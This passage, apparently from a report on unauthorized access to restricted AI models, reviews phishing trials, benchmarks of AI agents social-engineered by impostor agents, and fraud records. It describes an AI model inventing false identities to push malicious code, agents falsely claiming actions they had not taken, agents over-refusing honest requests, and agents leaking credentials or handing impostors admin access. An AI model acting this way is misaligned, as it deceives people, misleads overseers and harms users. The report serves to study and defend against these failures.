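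A direct measurement would also be difficult. Amazon's storage service returns different responses for public, private and unused names, so a researcher can classify each guess without an account. A model's server normally checks credentials first and rejects anyone without valid ones in the same way, whether the model's name is right or wrong. A scan of the internet could find a model that needs no login, but it would miss the fault in the Brackenhill example, where the server accepts a guessed name only from someone who already has a valid login.

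A researcher looking for that fault would need an account in each vendor environment and permission to try model names that the account should not be able to reach. Without permission, the test would be an intrusion. Developers, vendors and cloud companies could do the count more easily by searching their own logs for requests that named a model before its release and checking whether the server refused them. They would have to keep the logs long enough and collect them from every company that handles the requests.

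## Experiments on deceiving staff and AI agents

Researchers stage deception to measure how often it works. They send harmless phishing emails to employees, or set one AI program to deceive another, and count how many recipients comply. They can learn little about this from server logs because an impostor who tricks an employee into revealing a password leaves only a normal-looking login, unlike someone guessing URLs, who leaves a record of refused requests.

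### Phishing training at a hospital system

Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). The trial ran for eight months in 2023 (Jacobs, *Study shows mandatory cybersecurity courses do not stop phishing attacks*). Some employees who clicked on a fake link immediately saw a short lesson, a method known as embedded training. The researchers randomly assigned employees to receive lessons or none, so a difference between the groups is a fair measure of the lessons' effect.

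Employees who received phishing training fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Witts's *Phishing Training Falls Short* reports this figure from the researchers' talk at the Black Hat security conference. About 75 percent of employees spent a minute or less on the lessons, and a third closed the page without engaging with it, according to HR Dive.

The researchers also examined the annual security course that many employers require. Ariana Mirian told the public broadcaster KPBS that employees who had just taken it were as likely to click as those who had taken it 8, 10 or 12 months earlier (*Study concludes cybersecurity training doesn’t work*, 2025).

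Some trained employees clicked on fake links more often than untrained ones, but the lessons may not have caused this. Employees get more embedded lessons only by clicking on more fake links, and people who have clicked often are likely to do so again.

The subject of the email made far more difference than the training. According to UC San Diego, 1.82 percent of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8 percent clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. By the eighth month, more than half of the employees had clicked on at least one link. An employer could therefore judge the same staff safe or unsafe depending on how hard the test email is to spot.

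A small reduction in clicks also does little to protect an organisation that an intruder can enter through any one employee. Suppose 20 people at Brackenhill, the invented contractor, receive a message that fools 10 percent of readers. If they respond independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. Training that cut the click rate to 8.3 percent would reduce that chance only to about 82 percent.

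Earlier trials in other workplaces also give little reason to rely on embedded training. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that the training did not make them more resistant and could make them more susceptible. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that a lesson worked as well when employees received it later, under less time pressure, and that rewards did not help. Interviews with 25 participants suggested that the exercises can also leave people overconfident.

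All of these trials measured responses to simulated emails rather than intrusions. Someone who clicks may still notice the false address before typing a password, and a passkey would not work on the impostor's site.

### Messages written for one person

The hospital's emails went to large groups, but an impostor who wants a restricted model has reason to study a few people with access to it. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) tested targeted emails on 101 participants, divided into four groups. Among recipients of generic phishing emails, 12 percent clicked. The rate was 54 percent for emails that human experts wrote for each recipient, and also for emails from an AI system that did the research and writing on its own. With human help, the AI system's rate was 56 percent.

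If the groups were about equal in size, each had only about 25 people. A result of 54 percent in a group that size is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 73 percent, so the experiment can't show that the AI system and the experts were equally good. The gap between generic and targeted emails is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI system found accurate and useful information on 88 percent of its targets, so it could do the research that once made targeted phishing slow.

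Later results varied with the audience and the message. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 11 percent fell for them. This shows that AI authorship alone does not make an email persuasive. The drop from the earlier 54 percent does not mean that AI systems got worse at phishing, because neither the volunteers nor the emails were comparable.

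A phone call puts more pressure on the target, who has to answer at once. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo and colleagues (2024) built an AI caller and tested it on 240 participants. Many revealed sensitive information, including some whom the researchers had warned about such calls. A help desk would be a different test because its staff follow a procedure for confirming who is calling and can reset other people's logins.

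Security trainers usually explain such results by a few persuasion techniques. A message that appears to come from a manager uses authority, because refusing a superior can feel riskier than complying. Urgency leaves the target no time to check. A plausible work reason makes the request seem too routine to check. The hospital trial fits the last explanation best, since staff expect to hear about vacation policy from their employer. But its emails differed in several ways at once, so the trial can't show how much of the gap between 1.82 and 30.8 percent came from any one technique. To isolate a technique, researchers have to send two messages that differ only in whether they use it, which is easier to do with AI agents than with hospital staff.

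### AI agents with access to a user's accounts

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as answering email or making payments. Suppose the engineer at Larkfield, the invented hospital software firm, lets an agent use the company's API key for heron-2. An impostor who couldn't fool the engineer could then try to fool the agent.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this works across 11 models. The researchers simulated more than 30 applications, including a password manager, and wrote 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. In each task, another AI model, GPT-5.4, posed as someone the user might trust and wrote to the agent over many turns. GPT-5.4 could only send messages, and could not rewrite the agent's instructions or tamper with its tools.

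An attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorized payment or leaked credentials. The researchers judged this from the simulator's record of the agent's actions, so an attack did not count if the agent only sounded convinced. In Chinese, attacks succeeded against GPT-6 in 16.9 percent of tasks (27 of 160) and against Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, in 84.3 percent. The other nine models fell in between. In the English tests, which did not include GPT-6, success rates ranged from 38.8 to 94.4 percent across models.

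Workplace tasks, the most relevant to restricted models, were only one of eight subject areas. Attacks in this area succeeded 31.7 percent of the time in Chinese, the lowest rate of any area, but 65.0 percent in English. He and colleagues attribute the difference to language and culture. However, they wrote the two sets of tasks separately, so the English workplace tasks may have been harder to resist.

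The agents rarely checked what the impostor told them. Every model verified less than 32 percent of the claims it could have checked with its tools, for example by calling a relative. The average in Chinese was about 14.5 percent.

Models that verified more claims were not better at resisting attacks. DeepSeek-v4 verified the most claims, 31.6 percent, but still fell for 75 percent of the attacks. GPT-6 verified 13.8 percent and fell for the fewest attacks. He and colleagues conclude that GPT-6 relied on general caution, which can make an agent less useful. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 refused 45 percent of honest requests.

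Attacks became much more successful at the third of the benchmark's four difficulty levels. At the first two levels, the agent could contact people who would truthfully deny the impostor's story, while at the third it could reach nobody. At the fourth, accomplices confirmed the lie. He and colleagues therefore describe having somebody to ask as the primary defence. Their design doesn't establish this, because the impostor at the third level also knew much more about the user, including past transactions and medical records, which could also have caused the jump.

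In one recurring failure, the impostor sent the agent to a phishing page, and the agent fetched the user's real password from the password manager and typed it in. If an agent at Larkfield did this, it would give away the engineer's access without the engineer seeing a message.

Adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt helped some models but also caused problems. With the instructions, GPT-5.4 fell for only one of the 160 Chinese attacks, but it refused 55 percent of honest requests. When the impostor also hid direct commands to the agent in its messages, a technique called prompt injection, the attacks' success rate rose to 45 percent. GLM-5 fell for fewer attacks with the instructions but more often claimed to have done things it had not done. Agents in these tests sometimes reported calling the police when they had called nobody. A company investigating a suspected deception needs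 a record of the agent's actions because the agent's own account may be false.

Training protected one small model better than instructions did. He and colleagues had an attacking model invent new deceptions and trained Qwen3-8B against them, which cut the attack success rate from 84.3 to 38.8 percent. The trained model refused only 5 percent of honest requests.

### Reminding an agent of an earlier agreement

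The SEA impostors combined authority, urgency, emotional manipulation and small first requests, so the benchmark can't separate the effects of these tactics. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) varied one part of the message at a time. The target was an agent running Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Its user had asked it to prepare a short briefing but had not approved publication. A second agent, which was supposed to help, then pressed for the briefing's release and falsely claimed that publication had been approved.

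Boots ran 60 pairs of conversations. In both conversations of each pair, the target had earlier agreed to prepare the briefing and have it reviewed. In one of the two, the second agent also reminded the target of that agreement and presented it as a reason to go ahead with the release. The target requested unauthorized publication in 26 of 60 conversations without the reminder (43.3 percent) and in 58 of 60 with it (96.7 percent). In 32 pairs, the target refused without the reminder but made the request with it, and in no pair did the opposite happen.

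Success here meant only that the target asked to publish. A separate program compared each request with the user's actual permissions and blocked every unauthorized one. The target's briefings were accurate throughout, so a supervisor who judged the target by the quality of its work would have noticed nothing wrong.

Two details of the design make the result less dramatic than it looks. The reminder replaced a sentence asking the target to consider the proposal on its merits, and some of the difference may come from removing that sentence. The target also requested publication in all 60 conversations of another group, in which it had made no earlier agreement. The agreement included promises to be careful about evidence, so it may have made the target more cautious until the reminder cancelled the effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent that has agreed to something small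 is easier to deceive than one that has made no earlier agreement.

Boots tested authority in the same way and measured no effect. When the second agent asked for unapproved publication, the target complied in 60 of 60 conversations whether or not the sender claimed an official role, so a claim of authority could not have raised the rate. Boots cites an experiment by Meincke and colleagues (2026) in which appeals to authority and to earlier commitments could make language models more willing to grant objectionable requests, so claiming authority may well work on other models.

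Every sender in the study was the service it appeared to be, but none had the right to order publication. Giving the target more detail about where a report came from raised the rate of unauthorized requests from 47.5 to 76.25 percent. Boots did not establish why. When the target also received a check of the evidence and instructions to compare each action with its permissions, the rate fell to 15 percent, and the target still completed all 80 legitimate tasks in a parallel test. An AI agent can evidently confuse authentication with authorization, as a badly designed server does.

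### Posing as an agent's owner

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested false identities, which Boots did not. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to mislead or break six agents that ran continuously on their own virtual machines, with email accounts and access to Discord. Each agent was supposed to follow the orders of its owner, the person who had set it up.

One researcher asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to the owner's. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID number had not changed, and refused again. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name, Ash accepted them as the owner. It deleted the files that held its memory and settings, changed its name and gave the impostor administrative access.

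In the new channel, Ash had no record of the earlier refusals. A caller who fails with one help-desk worker can exploit the same gap by ringing back and reaching a colleague who doesn't know about the first call.

Shapira and colleagues counted the attack as a success because Ash carried out orders that only its owner was allowed to give. After the two weeks, another researcher used the same trick to make Ash email its entire contact list a fabricated accusation against a named person.

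These are case studies with no comparison group, and the team did not measure how often such attempts fail. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model, so its mistakes are weak evidence about agents built on other models. Still, one clear success shows that identifying an owner by display name is unsafe. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, though they warn that this is harder when an agent works across several services.

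The agents also caught some deceptions. In one case, an agent told another that it was complying with what looked like social engineering, and the two worked out a joint safety policy.

### The false identities that Claude Mythos 5 created

Researchers assigned the deception in these experiments, but in July 2026 a model deceived people without being told to, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. AISI had given several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with open internet access and the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 122 attempts. Claude Mythos 5, a later model in the same line as Mythos Preview, took 17 of them. These occurred in nine of its 43 attempts, according to Anthropic's *An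 alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several false identities to press one of them to approve the change. The Record reports that it posted endorsements from fake accounts and sent emails under invented names. After a GitHub user identified the malware, the model rewrote the code's history, called the malicious part an accident and timed new endorsements to look like independent opinions.

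The maintainer refused the code, so the false identities failed at their purpose, and AISI found no resulting harm. The attempt still shows that a model can invent a group of people who support each other's story, and keep using them when someone objects. This weakens the common precaution of having an employee check a doubtful request with a second person, because that person could be another invention of the same program, like the accomplices in the SEA benchmark.

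Such identities are probably cheap to create, since Mythos 5 made them while working on another task, but AISI published no cost figure. A false identity can also outlast the attempt that created it. AISI found that one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and that agents in later attempts found and used them.

Other models might behave similarly. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode with simulated responses, so no real person was involved. Six of the seven models they compared frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked directly, they answered that it would harm real people. The replays measured whether a model continued the attack on the project, which doesn't require false identities, so the evidence that a model will invent supporters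 unprompted comes mainly from the original incident.

AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Mythos 5 had unusual freedom in the test, and it often reasoned, wrongly, that the people it was deceiving were part of the simulation. A person who deliberately used a model to invent colleagues would not need the model to make that mistake.

### From staged tests to a contractor with access

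The percentages in these studies are not comparable, because each study counted a different event.

| Study | Target | What counted as success | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Hospital employees | Falling for a simulated phishing email | Whether an intruder could then have logged in |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 participants | A click on a link | The same question, for a targeted email |
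| He and colleagues | Agents on 11 models | An unauthorized payment or leaked credentials | What controls outside the agent would have stopped |
| Boots | Agents on one small model | A request for an unapproved action | Whether other models behave alike |
| Shapira and colleagues | Live agents | Obeying an order reserved for the owner | How often such attempts fail |

General advice was a weak defence by itself in the experiments on both people and agents. The hospital's lessons barely changed what employees did, and safety instructions made some agents refuse honest work while leaving them open to a different kind of attack. Employees and agents both complied readily with a request that seemed to follow from their ordinary work. Controls that didn't depend on the target's judgement, such as the program that blocked every unauthorized request in Boots's study, were more reliable.

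An attacker can privately test hundreds of messages on a copy of an open model before contacting a real agent that uses the same model, but can't rehearse on a copy of a particular employee. An employee who recognises a deception can also warn the others. *Phishing in Organizations* found that a button for reporting suspicious emails let a company use its staff as a practical detection system.

An intruder trying to reach heron-3 through a Brackenhill employee would have several advantages over the hospital researchers. The intruder could choose the most promising person, try again after a failure and use details from stolen files, as the Discord group reportedly did with data from Mercor. Heiding's 54 percent is therefore a better guide to the danger than the hospital's 1.82 percent, though it comes from a small group and counts only clicks. However, Brackenhill's staff may be harder to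 fool than the average hospital employee because they work with AI systems every day, but none of the experiments here tested that.

The results for agents may overstate the risk in some ways and understate it in others. A company could give its agent narrower permissions than the SEA agents had, and newer models may be harder to deceive, since most of the models in that benchmark were no longer their makers' best by the time it appeared. But the benchmark's impostor was an AI model following a script written in advance, and a skilled person with time to study one company might succeed more often.

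None of the experiments covers what probably happened with Mythos Preview, where the contractor's employee seems to have helped the group knowingly. Training in how to spot impostors would not have dissuaded that person. An employer could test the more ordinary risk of staff being deceived by having a trusted outsider, with management's consent, phone its help desk and ask for a colleague's login. The employer would count how many calls led to a login reset and how many help desk workers first called the colleague back on a number already in the company's records.

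## Records of false workers and false customers

For years, North Korean programmers have taken remote jobs at American companies under other people's names. Once hired, they log in as ordinary employees. US prosecutors have convicted several people who helped them, and the guilty pleas show how an impostor gets through a real hiring process, which staged experiments can't show. Less is publicly known about false customers, who open accounts under invented or borrowed names, because the company they deceive holds the evidence and decides how much to publish.

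### How a borrowed identity gets through hiring

The scheme starts with a real American's name, which is often stolen. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, both of New Jersey, helped overseas workers use at least 80 stolen identities to get jobs at more than 100 US companies between about 2021 and October 2024. In April 2026 a federal judge sentenced Kejia Wang to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to seven years and eight months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

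Some Americans willingly lend their names to overseas workers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* describes three men who let such workers use their names on false résumés and job applications. One of them, Alexander Travis, was a serving soldier who received at least $51,397 for his part. The applicants passed video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. The Justice Department doesn't explain who appeared at each check, but if the American gave his own fingerprints, they would have matched his records.

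The employer then posts a laptop to the new employee's supposed home. A helper in the United States receives it and sets it up so the worker can control it from abroad. Travis and the other two men installed remote-access software. The Wangs' helpers also attached KVM switches, devices that let someone operate a computer's keyboard, screen and mouse from elsewhere. A home with many such machines is called a laptop farm. Christina Chapman of Arizona labelled each laptop in hers with the company that sent it and the stolen identity that went with it, according to Fortune (2025).

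From then on, the employer sees one of its own laptops connecting from an American address. In two further cases, the employers believed that the workers were in the helpers' homes, according to HSToday's *DOJ Sentences 2 Men in North Korean Remote IT Worker Scheme*. The employer pays wages into a bank account in the borrowed name or to a shell company, and most of the money goes overseas.

The impostor doesn't need to steal a login, because the employer issues one. If Brackenhill, the invented contractor, hired such a worker to rate heron-2's answers, it would give the worker a genuine account with access to heron-2. It might also mail a hardware security key with the laptop, and the helper could plug it in and touch it when prompted, so even phishing-resistant authentication would let the impostor in.

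Another helper, a Ukrainian named Oleksandr Didenko, ran a website where overseas workers could buy or rent identities to use on freelance job platforms. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. The figures for Chapman come from the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*.

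| Defendants | Identities | US employers deceived | How the workers got the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang | At least 80 | More than 100 | Theft |
| Chapman | 68 | 309 | Theft |
| Didenko | Up to 871 | 40 | Purchase or rental |
| Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay | 3 | Number not published | Loan by the owners |

The number of identities is a poor guide to the number of jobs. Each of Chapman's identities was used at four or five employers on average. Didenko managed more than twenty identities for every company that hired one of his clients, so many of them may never have won anyone a job.

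These records show that ordinary hiring checks can fail repeatedly, and for years. How often the checks fail can't be calculated from the records, because prosecutors count the employers that hired an impostor but not those that turned one away.

### AI companies as targets

The victim in these prosecutions that most resembles an AI company is a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Between 19 January and 2 April 2024, one of the Wangs' overseas partners used the contractor's laptop to open technical files without authorization. Some of the stolen files were subject to US arms-export rules. Nothing in the U.S. Department of Justice's account suggests that the contractor ran a restricted model.

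The Justice Department's announcements don't name the employers, so a developer of restricted models could be among them. Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies in April 2026 to ask how they guard against Chinese espionage, including "corporate infiltration", according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). The letter doesn't identify a false worker at any of the nine companies.

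Most of the North Korean workers seem to have wanted wages. The Wangs' scheme earned more than $5 million from over 100 companies, very roughly $50,000 from each. But the workers still got whatever access came with the job, and the Justice Department reports that some have stolen data and extorted their employers. A firm like Brackenhill, which hires remote staff for routine tasks, is probably easier to enter this way than the developer whose models it tests.

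Better hiring checks can expose a false worker who uses a stolen identity. They are less effective when someone has lent the worker an identity, because the documents are real, though an unannounced meeting in person might reveal that the owner of the name can't do the work. No hiring check would have stopped a genuine employee who later decided to share a login with friends, as the contractor's employee in the Mythos Preview case apparently did.

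### Fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

A customer faces far fewer questions than a job applicant. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so the laboratories could not have signed up openly.

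They wanted the answers for distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can use the same method to copy abilities that would take much longer to develop independently.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
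| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

MiniMax accounts for nearly 80 percent of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1 percent. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

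The laboratories gained access through commercial resellers, which run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. The number of accounts is therefore not a measure of how many people were behind them. Anthropic found that resellers most often exploited its schemes for students and teachers, security researchers and start-ups, and it has tightened verification for all three. The abuse of the scheme for security researchers is relevant to restricted models because developers now offer those models to the same group.

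Anthropic made the second accusation in a letter dated 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren of the Senate Banking Committee. It accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, of holding more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a news report carried by Euronext. Anthropic called the campaign "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date" in the letter, as quoted by Quartz (2026).

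The totals are huge, but they average only about 26 exchanges per account per day over the 45 days. A programmer who uses Claude at work could easily send as many, so a limit on each account would have caught few of these accounts unless it also hampered honest customers. Similarities between accounts exposed the earlier campaigns. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic describes near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

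The campaigns are evidence of how well a false customer can pass the ordinary sign-up, where Anthropic asked for much less proof than it asks of applicants for its restricted models. Neither accusation concerns unauthorized use of a restricted model. The letter warned that distillation could help China match Mythos Preview's abilities sooner, but it did not claim that the accounts had gained access to Mythos Preview.

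Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and Anthropic's February post includes no reply from the other three companies. Both primary documents give only the accuser's side. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in the February attributions and that industry partners had seen the same actors in some cases, but it did not publish the metadata outsiders would need to check the attributions. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, which is relevant to whether distillation is wrong but not to whether the customers lied about who they were.

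Anthropic also had reasons to publicize the campaigns. It used the February disclosure to argue for tighter controls on AI chip exports to China. By June it was asking the government for help against distillation, which existing export controls don't cover, according to Osmonbekov's *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026). But a company preparing to sell shares gains little by announcing that rivals can copy its product, so Anthropic is less likely to have invented the campaigns outright.

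Anthropic called the 24,000 accounts fraudulent but did not say what name or document was used to open each one. Rodger Desai, who runs Prove, a company that sells identity checks, went further than this supports. His article *The Access Layer Is Now a National Security Asset* (Desai, 2026) says each account was "a fabricated identity" that Anthropic had accepted without challenge. A reseller could have paid real people to open the accounts, as the North Korean workers' helpers paid people to host laptops, and a check for fabricated identities would have missed those accounts.

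### Stolen and resold access

The resellers also serve ordinary buyers who want cheap access. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes an investigation by Okta, which sells login and identity products. Okta found sellers offering access to AI models for 70 to 90 percent less than the usual subscription price. The sellers got this access by taking over other people's accounts or by using false accounts to collect free credits.

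Account takeover usually starts with an infostealer, a malicious program that copies saved logins from an infected computer. The victim may have installed it along with a pirated game. The thief looks for API keys and session tokens, which give access without a password or second factor. One software architect received a $25,000 bill for use he had not authorized, and an organization lost nearly $1 million before it noticed.

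Okta analysed a collection of stolen data released on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and contained thousands of unexpired session tokens for large technology and AI companies, along with dozens of working API keys.

The figure of 5,871 machines is not a count of stolen AI accounts, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon each use one login for many services. A stolen Google token might belong to somebody who only reads email. The collection is also a single release that Okta happened to examine, so it can't show what share of all AI accounts thieves have taken. Kirk doesn't report finding a login to a restricted model.

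The other method is to exploit promotions. One reseller gathered $100 bonus credits from Amazon's cloud service and used them to pay for its customers' requests to Claude. A configuration error by the operators revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. Start-up credits are a more valuable target, because Google offers a single company up to $350,000 and Anthropic up to $100,000.

Okta also watched sign-ups at an AI video company that offers free trials. In one month it logged more than 105,000 attempts from 251 IP addresses, or about 14 per address per day. Many used disposable email addresses. Kirk doesn't report how many attempts produced a working account. They are also weak evidence about programmes that ask for a passport, because a false customer needs little more than an email address to get a free trial.

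Okta's commercial interest is clearest in its advice. Kirk recommends an Okta product by name for detecting reused tokens. He also reports that Okta has not yet seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks. Passkeys may well deter bulk registration, because they are hard to produce by the thousand. But fraudsters would also have no reason to use them if few of the services they target require them, and Okta's observation fits either explanation.

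### What approval programmes check

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask applicants for their restricted models to prove who they are and what work they do. OpenAI set out to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), while Anthropic was choosing the members of Project Glasswing itself. Their approaches have since become more similar. An independent researcher with a paid Claude plan can now apply for Anthropic's lowest tier, which includes Mythos models, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

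The programmes combine several kinds of check:

- **The person.** Anthropic may ask for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. It refuses photocopies and digital IDs. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. OpenAI requires a government ID check and a "know your customer" check of the kind that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.
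- **The organisation.** Anthropic asks for a legal name, an address and a business registration number.
- **The work.** Every applicant to Anthropic's programme describes their security work. A testing firm that wants the middle tier must also supply proof in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered flaw. A small firm without these must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.
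- **The account.** OpenAI's hardware-key rule for Daybreak, also known as Trusted Access for Cyber, applies to individual members. OpenAI's help page gave existing ones until 1 October 2026 to comply, a month later than first announced. Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login in its lowest tier from 15 December.

Passing every check doesn't guarantee admission. Anthropic also considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over access, and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every top-tier application with the US government, but it moved existing Glasswing members into that tier without requiring new approval for the models they already used. OpenAI excludes some regions.

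OpenAI says its programme terms also require customers to cover third-party claims arising from prohibited use of their approved credentials, without the usual limits on customers' liability. This gives an honest company a strong reason to watch its logins, but it would not worry an impostor who applied through a shell company with no assets, like those the Wangs set up.

### The June 2026 order and proof of nationality

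None of these checks was designed to sort users by citizenship. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

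Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

A jailbreak, rather than an impostor, had prompted the order. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws and that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

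A user's nationality is hard to establish from a request. An IP address shows at best where a connection comes from, and a reseller or a laptop farm can supply an American address. A filter based on location would misclassify both a Canadian in Boston and an American in Toronto. Checking documents at sign-up is more reliable, but a driving licence, which Anthropic accepts as proof of identity, generally doesn't prove citizenship.

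API keys make users' nationalities even harder to check. Suppose Larkfield, the invented hospital software firm, has one approved administrator and 40 engineers whose programs share a key for heron-2. Tallowmere could examine the administrator's passport and still know nothing about the engineers. Larkfield would have to collect its employees' nationalities and give separate credentials to those the order allowed. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider such internal controls.

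Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Desai had predicted that the shutdown would instead end with Anthropic readmitting Americans who submitted an ID.

Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department said in its letter of 30 June that Anthropic no longer needed a licence even for a "deemed export", which means giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The government had therefore dropped the requirement without deciding how a company could meet it.

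On 3 August, five senators asked the administration whether it would again use export controls against foreign nationals in the country, and under what legal authority. They also asked how officials would avoid cutting off foreign employees who pose no security risk (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). To prepare for another such order, a developer would need to record every user's nationality in advance, which would mean collecting passports from people who might otherwise never have to show them.

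### Whether identity checks keep impostors out

Identity checks are most useful against people who need many accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that a verified account costs $40 on the black market. Someone who needs 25,000 accounts would have to pay $1 million, plus $40 to replace each account the developer bans. If accounts required only an email address, the same person would pay almost nothing. But an impostor needs only one account to use a restricted model, so a $40 price would not deter them.

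Hudson Rock, a company that sells data about infected computers, argues that the checks will fail altogether. *The Pulling of Mythos Offline*, published on its site InfoStealers, lists four ways around them: stolen session tokens, accounts already verified by someone else, stolen or forged documents, and faked video for the live selfie. The article also cites cryptocurrency exchanges, which have required ID for years and still admit criminals, and shows advertisements for verified AI accounts.

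An advertisement shows that somebody is offering an account for sale, but not that the account works or opens a restricted model. Hudson Rock also counts more than 30,000 stolen corporate logins related to OpenAI, but doesn't indicate that any belonged to an approved member of OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. The article appeared before companies had introduced the stricter checks expected of them, so it is a forecast based on other industries, not a test of these programmes.

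The Georgia prosecutions support the same objection more strongly. Travis and the other two men were real Americans with genuine documents, and even employers who took fingerprints hired the wrong workers. A person willing to lend a name for a job could presumably also hold up a passport and take a selfie for an AI company. Such a person would find it harder to meet Anthropic's requirement for a public record of security work, but that requirement applies in full only above the lowest tier.

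Approval also doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. Graham Helton, a security researcher, joined an earlier version of Anthropic's programme in April 2026, a few days after applying. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, judged that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust", and reported that Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote ransomware for him, which his approval did not cover. He was a genuine researcher, so his test is better evidence about the model's remaining safeguards than about the ID check. Anthropic has since added tiers and evidence requirements.

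OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, states that identification and details of the applicant's work "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and operate alongside other safeguards. An ID on file helps investigators find a customer who misuses an account in their own name, but if a thief has taken over the account, the ID leads investigators to the victim.

The burden on honest researchers varies widely. One practitioner got Anthropic's approval in about three hours, according to AppSec Santa (2026). Red-team applicants, who test defences by attacking them, wait longer than Anthropic's two-week target because of high demand. A member since April said in a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, that they had to open a new account because a work email address didn't qualify for the required security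 settings. The new account passed the identity check, but OpenAI still refused it access.

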